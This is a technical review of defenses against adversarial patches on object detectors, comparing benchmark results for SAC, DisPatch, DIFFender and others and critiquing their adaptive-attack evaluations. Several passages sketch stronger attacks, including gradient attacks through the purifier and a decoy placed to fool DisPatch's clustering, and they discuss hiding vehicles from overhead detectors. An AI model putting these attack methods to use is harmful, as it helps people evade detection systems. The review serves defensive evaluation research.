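A patch remover changes only the region it flags as a possible patch, so it avoids adding noise to the whole image. Most patch removers for box detectors come from research on pedestrians in ground-level photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tests 11 patch defenses under the same conditions, using 94 patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Each patch appears in 1,000 photographs from COCO and the pedestrian dataset INRIA-Person. The attacker knew the detector's weights, and in the attacks meant to hide people, every person carried a patch.

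These are the defenses that matter most here:

- Segment and Complete (SAC) comes from Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*. A network marks the pixels that look like part of a patch, and a second step extends the marked area to a full square and paints it black.
- Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, meaning dense and unpredictable detail. An autoencoder completes the outline of each region, and Jedi fills the region from its surroundings.
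- PAD looks for regions whose content and texture don't fit the surroundings. It traces their outlines with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and needs no training of its own.
- NutNet cuts the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild only clean images. It paints a block gray if the autoencoder rebuilds it badly.
- DIFFender comes from Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*. It finds a patch by comparing several denoised versions of the image, then inpaints it with the same diffusion model.
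- ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part blanked out, and merges the boxes. It is a certified defense, which means it can prove that no attack within its assumptions will hide certain objects.

The table shows the benchmark's results for ordinary attacks meant to hide people. The last column gives the lowest score in this comparison, which covers only some of the benchmark's patches.

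| Defense | Clean images (AP, %) | Patched, average (AP, %) | Patched, lowest (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |

Locating the patch precisely mattered less than one might expect. The patch detector NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet, whose outlines were only average. The choice of fill for the patch area also mattered little. Black worked somewhat better than gray, and inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others.

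### Which defenses lost most when the attacker adapted

In the benchmark, adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC and local gradients smoothing. They reduced NutNet's performance more than DIFFender's, while PAD and Jedi remained effective. The paper attributes PAD's resistance to its complexity and DIFFender's to its randomness. Jedi looks for high entropy, which effective patches need, so an attacker who lowers a patch's entropy to evade Jedi also weakens the patch.

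But the attacks were not equally strong. For SAC, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, the testers reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers, a shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues warned against. For PAD, they found they couldn't trace gradients through the Segment Anything Model, so they only constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings, without using any feedback from PAD.

PAD's good result is therefore weak evidence that it is robust. The Segment Anything Model is a neural network with public weights, so most of its computation has gradients. An attacker could use BPDA for the surrounding steps that don't, or optimize the patch with queries alone. Until someone tries this, the result may only reflect that PAD was too complex for the testers to attack properly.

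Jedi also did much worse when Kang and colleagues attacked it with BPDA on an ImageNet classifier, using 512 photographs that the undefended classifier labeled correctly. Accuracy with Jedi was 92.2% on clean images and 67.6% under one patch attack, but only 20.3% under another, LaVAN. With a second classifier, accuracy under LaVAN was 12.1%. Classification is a different task from detection, but an attacker able to pick either attack would use LaVAN.

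### Segment and Complete on overhead images

Liu and colleagues' test of SAC is the best adaptive test of a patch remover on overhead images, and one of the oldest. They attacked the patch locator and the detector together on 1,000 images from xView, a large set of satellite images with labeled boxes.

SAC's locator is a U-Net that is first trained on 55,000 attacked images. It is then trained adversarially, using PGD to find patches that it fails to mark. This second step doesn't involve the detector, so one locator can work with several detectors.

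The second step assumes that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. If $\hat M$ is the U-Net's mask and $Q$ a square of $s \times s$ pixels, SAC covers every $Q$ for which

$$\frac{d_H(\hat M, Q)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

where $d_H$ counts the pixels on which the mask and the square disagree. Suppose an attacker makes the U-Net miss 700 of the 2,500 pixels in a 50 × 50 patch. SAC starts with γ = 0.1, which tolerates 250 wrong pixels, and finds no matching square. It then raises γ to 0.37, which tolerates 925, and now covers the whole patch. As long as the U-Net's errors stay within the tolerance, this step is certain to cover the patch completely.

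The attack ran PGD for 200 steps on one randomly placed patch per image. It handled the thresholds with a straight-through estimator, a form of BPDA that treats each threshold as the identity function when computing gradients. Liu and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of passing gradients through the square-completion step, but both weakened the attack. The table gives mAP50 for a Faster R-CNN detector.

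| Defense on xView (mAP50, %) | Clean | 50-pixel patch, ordinary | 50-pixel patch, adaptive | 100-pixel patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3 | 19.3 | 11.2 | 8.3 |
| Smoothing, 3-pixel window | 21.8 | 16.2 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 19.1 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial training | 22.2 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| SAC | 27.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 22.1 |

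SAC keeps 81% to 90% of the clean score under adaptive attack and does not lower the score on clean images. Most of its robustness comes from its two unusual steps, adversarially training the U-Net and completing the squares. With 100-pixel patches, the score was 11.1% with the U-Net alone, 15.4% with adversarial training, and 22.1% with square completion as well.

On an overhead detector, JPEG compression helps against attacks that ignore it but loses most of its benefit when the attacker accounts for it. Filters also reduce clean accuracy more on overhead images. JPEG lowered clean mAP by 14% of its value on xView but by only 7% on COCO, and smoothing lowered it by 20% on xView and 6% on COCO. The larger drops on xView would be consistent with filters mainly harming small objects, though the datasets differ in many ways.

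### Why SAC did so much worse in later tests

These results are hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where even ordinary patches got past SAC. *DisPatch* also found that SAC barely helped on INRIA-Person, raising average mAP under attack from 68.6% to 70.1%.

The most likely explanation is that SAC was trained on noisy patches made with PGD, while many of the later patches are smooth or imitate natural images. In a separate test in the benchmark, AP under AdvCloak, a patch designed for clothing, was only 4.2% with the original SAC but 71.3% after SAC was retrained on a wide range of other patches. More varied training data therefore helps a lot against non-adaptive attacks, but the paper reports no adaptive attack on the retrained version.

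If patches made without any knowledge of SAC can defeat it on photographs of people, the adaptive attack Liu and colleagues used on xView probably wasn't the strongest available. A stronger one would start from a smooth or natural-looking patch and optimize it through SAC. The 24.4% score is therefore best read as an upper limit on SAC's robustness.

The test also differs from an attempt to hide a vehicle because the patch was placed at random and the attack could lower mAP by creating false detections as well as by hiding objects. Blacking out the patch removes the false detections, but if the patch lies on a car, part of the car stays hidden. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with random black blocks, but this would give up the main advantage of a purifier, which is that the detector needs no retraining.

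Scale is another problem. xView images have a resolution of about 30 cm per pixel. At that scale, a 50-pixel patch would be 15 meters wide, and even the smallest patch SAC assumes, at 25 pixels, would be 7.5 meters. The roof patches Du and colleagues printed would measure about 4 × 3 pixels. SAC would need different settings and probably a new locator to find patches that small, and the locator might then mistake cars for patches.

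### How DisPatch regenerates an image

The locators above have to recognize a patch, either from examples or from some property such as entropy. *DisPatch* instead redraws the whole image with a diffusion model and checks which parts came out differently. It works as follows:

1. It resizes the image to 512 × 512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells, each 16 pixels wide.
2. A diffusion inpainter fills in all the white cells, using the black cells as context. A second pass fills in the black cells from the original white ones.
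3. DisPatch combines the newly drawn cells into a complete regenerated image $\tilde I$.
4. It measures how far each pixel's color has moved from the original image $I$, blurs this map of distances, and splits the pixels into two groups with k-means clustering. One group has changed little and the other a lot.
5. It replaces the pixels that changed a lot and keeps the rest:

$$\hat I = A \odot \tilde I + (1-A)\odot I$$

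Here $A$ is 1 for the pixels that changed a lot and 0 for the others. The inpainter is an existing model and runs five denoising steps in each pass. The defender doesn't have to train anything or collect examples of patches.

Clustering always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces some pixels in every image, including clean ones. In the paper's examples, these are mostly pixels along edges. Replacing them does little harm if the regenerated edges look like the originals, so DisPatch doesn't need to decide whether an image contains a patch.

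The table gives averages over three attacks and three detectors on the 288 test images of INRIA-Person. The attacks are AdvPatch, a standard printable patch; NatPatch, which imitates natural images; and AdvTexture, a clothing pattern. Average recall is averaged over several IoU thresholds, so it also reflects how accurately the detector places its boxes.

| Defense | Clean, mAP50 (%) | Clean, average recall (%) | Attacked, mAP50 (%) | Attacked, average recall (%) |
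|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 62.7 |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 61.0 |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 69.6 | 83.4 | 63.7 |
| PAD | 93.9 | 71.5 | 87.2 | 68.1 |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 | 66.7 |

DisPatch has the highest mAP50 under attack, though PAD has better recall. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100 data-center graphics card, while PAD takes more than a minute.

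With YOLOv3, painting the suspicious pixels gray worked almost as well against AdvPatch as DisPatch's usual method of filling them with regenerated content (89.7% compared with 90.3%), so finding the patch accounts for nearly all of the benefit against that attack. The regenerated content mattered more against NatPatch, where it raised mAP from 78.0% to 84.0%. Replacing the whole image instead of only the suspicious pixels gave worse results on both clean and attacked images.

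### Why clean scores can rise

On clean images, DisPatch raises mAP50 from 93.9% to 95.1% but lowers average recall from 71.8% to 70.5%. This may be because the inpainter and the detectors were all trained on COCO. Regenerated details may more closely resemble the detector's training data, which would raise its confidence, even if the outlines of people become slightly less accurate.

Kazoom, Birman and Hadar (2024), in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, saw a stronger version of this effect with a YOLOv5 detector. Restoring patched images with a latent diffusion model raised the average detection confidence above that on the original images. They think this suggests that the model often reconstructs an object's features better than the original image shows them. This is a questionable advantage for surveillance, because such a model may also invent objects.

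### A physical test with a strict threshold

The DisPatch paper also includes a physical test in which a person wore a printed patch 12 inches (30 cm) square. Over 600 video frames, the patch succeeded against undefended YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the lighting, and in 17% to 26% with DisPatch. NutNet did nearly as well, at 23% to 27%.

The test counted an attack as successful whenever the detector's confidence stayed at or below 0.9. The usual detection threshold is 0.5, so many of the people counted as hidden may still have been detectable in normal use. The paper gives no results for the same people without a patch or with a plain one, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success against the undefended detector was due to the adversarial pattern.

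### An adaptive attack weaker than the ordinary one

*DisPatch* assumes an attacker who knows the weights of both the detector and the defense. For the adaptive test, it adds a second term to the attack's loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{attack}} + \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}\big(\lVert \delta - \tilde\delta\rVert_2\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch and $\tilde\delta$ is the inpainter's replacement for it. The attacker minimizes $L$, so the new term, weighted by α, favors patches that regeneration leaves unchanged and that therefore don't look suspicious. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP50, which is 93.4% on clean images with DisPatch.

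| α | AdvPatch, no defense (%) | AdvPatch, with DisPatch (%) | NatPatch, no defense (%) | NatPatch, with DisPatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary attack) | 49.8 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 86.8 |

The ordinary attack is the strongest in both DisPatch columns, although the paper concludes that DisPatch is robust. An attacker who knows about DisPatch can still choose the ordinary patch, so the penalty was a poor way to use that knowledge.

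The main problem is that the paper describes no loss on the purified image, which is the only image the detector receives when DisPatch is on. $L_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is the loss from the original attack, which lowers the detector's confidence on the patched image before purification. The optimization therefore searches for a patch that fools the undefended detector and also survives regeneration, although the attacker needs neither. A patch could change completely during regeneration and still succeed if the inpainted replacement also hides the person.

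The paper explains the failure by showing that the gradients of the two terms conflict for almost the whole optimization. This shows that patches that fool the detector alone tend not to survive regeneration, but it doesn't rule out other patches that defeat the complete system.

A proper test would optimize the patch through DisPatch and the detector together, like the attack proposed above for Pathak and colleagues' autoencoder. DisPatch runs its diffusion network ten times, in two passes of five steps, while DiffPure needs about 100 runs for a tiny CIFAR-10 image. Researchers have computed full gradients through DiffPure, so it should be possible to do so through DisPatch. The attack would need BPDA with a smooth ramp for the clustering step and EOT for the randomness.

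Such an attack has a good chance of influencing the inpainter's output. On a person about 200 pixels tall, the AdvPatch in these tests is roughly 43 pixels high and spans almost three cells of the checkerboard. When the inpainter fills in one cell, its input can include parts of the patch in neighboring cells, and it may continue their pattern. The paper notes that patterns resembling the patch sometimes remain visible in the output.

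An attacker could also exploit the clustering by placing a decoy elsewhere in the scene that is harder to predict than the patch. Suppose regeneration changes ordinary pixels by 0.05, the patch by 0.4, and the decoy by 1.2. The boundary between the two clusters then lies at about 0.6, so DisPatch replaces the decoy and keeps the patch. The paper doesn't test such decoys.

### The adaptive tests of DIFFender and DiffPAD

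DIFFender and DiffPAD also rely on diffusion models, but their evaluations cover only classification and face recognition. Kang and colleagues developed DIFFender after observing that DiffPure doesn't work on patches, because light noise leaves the patch in place and noise heavy enough to remove it destroys the rest of the image.

DIFFender uses this failure to locate the patch. It adds a medium amount of noise to the image and denoises it in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once without. The two results differ most where the patch is. DIFFender averages three such comparisons to get a mask, expands the mask slightly, and inpaints the area it covers. Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts on eight attacked images.

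Their adaptive attack ran for 100 steps on 512 ImageNet photographs. It combined BPDA, a straight-through estimator for the mask's threshold, and EOT for the random noise. These are appropriate methods, but the results contain two warning signs.

One classifier defended by DIFFender was 93.8% accurate on clean images and 94.5% accurate under the adaptive version of the standard patch attack, so the attack had no measurable effect. Without a defense, the attack reduced accuracy to 1.6%.

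Second, an attack that places realistic stickers did more damage than the gradient attacks. The table shows results for the other classifier, Inception-v3.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Accuracy, no defense (%) | Accuracy, with DIFFender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvP, gradient attack | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| LaVAN, gradient attack | 8.2 | 71.9 |
| RHDE, sticker placement | 39.8 | 53.5 |

RHDE is by far the weakest of the three attacks against the undefended classifier but the strongest against DIFFender. It searches for the best place for its sticker, while the gradient attacks place their patches at random, which explains some of the difference. An attacker with full knowledge could combine the location search with a gradient attack and should do better than with either alone. The accuracy of 53.5% is closer to DIFFender's real robustness than 88.3% is, but it may still be too high.

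DIFFender also did poorly on detectors in the benchmark, with an average AP of 56.2% under ordinary attack. The testers rebuilt it partly from the paper's description because the released code was incomplete, so their version may be worse than the original.

*DiffPAD*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, locates the patch by shrinking the image, restoring the lost detail with a diffusion model, and finding where the restored image differs most from the input. It estimates the patch's area from the size of the differences, slides a square of that area over the image to find the best match, and inpaints the square. This takes two rounds of diffusion per image, compared with at least four for DIFFender.

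On Inception-v3, DiffPAD kept 90.0% accuracy under AdvP and 88.3% under LaVAN. These figures are higher than DIFFender's, but Fu and colleagues copied DIFFender's results from its paper and tested DiffPAD with an attack that seems weaker. They used BPDA on the assumption that the defense returns the clean image, didn't approximate the locator separately, and didn't mention EOT. When the purifier has replaced a patch completely, such a gradient describes how to change the inpainted content, which the attacker doesn't control, and not how to evade the locator.

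The adaptive attack also ran for only 100 steps, compared with 500 for the ordinary attacks in the same paper, even though BPDA normally needs more steps.

| Defense | Task in the adaptive test | How the attack accounted for the defense | Clean score (%) | Score under adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Overhead detection (mAP50) | Gradient through locator and detector | 27.2 | 22.1 to 24.4 |
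| DisPatch | Person detection (mAP50) | Penalty for patches that change | 93.4 | 84.5 to 90.8 |
| DIFFender | Classification (accuracy) | BPDA, straight-through estimator and EOT | 91.4 | 71.9 to 88.3 |
| DiffPAD | Classification (accuracy) | BPDA with the identity | 94.1 | 88.3 to 90.0 |

Of the four tests, only the one for SAC involved both attacking a box detector and measuring success after purification. The attack used to test DIFFender was more thorough than the one used on DiffPAD, and the one used on DisPatch was the least informative. The tasks and attacks differ too much to rank the defenses by their scores.

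### Vehicles seen from above

DisPatch shrinks every image to 512 × 512 pixels before regenerating it. A satellite frame 4,000 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of almost 8, which reduces a 40-pixel car to about 5 pixels. Few detectors would find such a car reliably, even without an attack.

The checkerboard makes this worse. A car 5 pixels square has a 46% chance of lying entirely inside one 16-pixel cell. The inpainter then has no part of the car to work from and will probably fill the cell with plain road. Because this changes the car's pixels a lot, DisPatch may treat them as a patch and replace them with road. In the DisPatch paper's own tests, larger cells sometimes covered small objects, and the inpainter removed them. Halving the cell size gave the inpainter too little context and lowered YOLOv3's clean mAP from 93.4% to 87.5%, so smaller cells aren't a solution.

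The operator can avoid shrinking the frame by cutting it into 512-pixel tiles. A 4,000-pixel-square frame makes 64 tiles, which take about 20 seconds at the reported speed. With 30% overlap, it makes 121 tiles, which take about 39 seconds. These times are acceptable for reviewing stored satellite images but not for a drone following a vehicle, although several graphics cards in parallel would shorten them. PAD, at about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark, would take more than half an hour for the 64 tiles.

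At full resolution, a 40-pixel car spans two and a half cells, so the inpainter always sees part of it. A 12.7-pixel car rarely fits inside one cell, but the inpainter may see only a narrow strip of it. It would be easy to test on clean images whether that strip is enough. The inpainter would probably also need training on overhead images, since diffusion models tend to do worse on images from an unfamiliar source.

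Other locators may also confuse vehicles with patches. In the benchmark's physical tests, PAD often mistook people for patches and performed worse than defenses it had beaten in the digital tests. A lone ship on open water fits its surroundings even less than a person on a street does, so PAD might mistake it for a patch too. Jedi might instead miss patches in a crowded car park, where much of the scene has high entropy and a patch would stand out less.

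ObjectSeeker's guarantee holds only if the image contains one patch, or a small known number of them. In the INRIA-Person tests, most images had several patches, and average mAP under attack was 49.7% with ObjectSeeker, lower than with no defense. ObjectSeeker could in principle allow for more patches, but according to the benchmark, the computation required then grows exponentially. VisDrone's drone images contain about 41 objects on average, and an attacker with several vehicles could put a patch on each. Cutting the image into tiles would help where vehicles are far apart, but a single tile of a car park or a convoy could still contain many patches.
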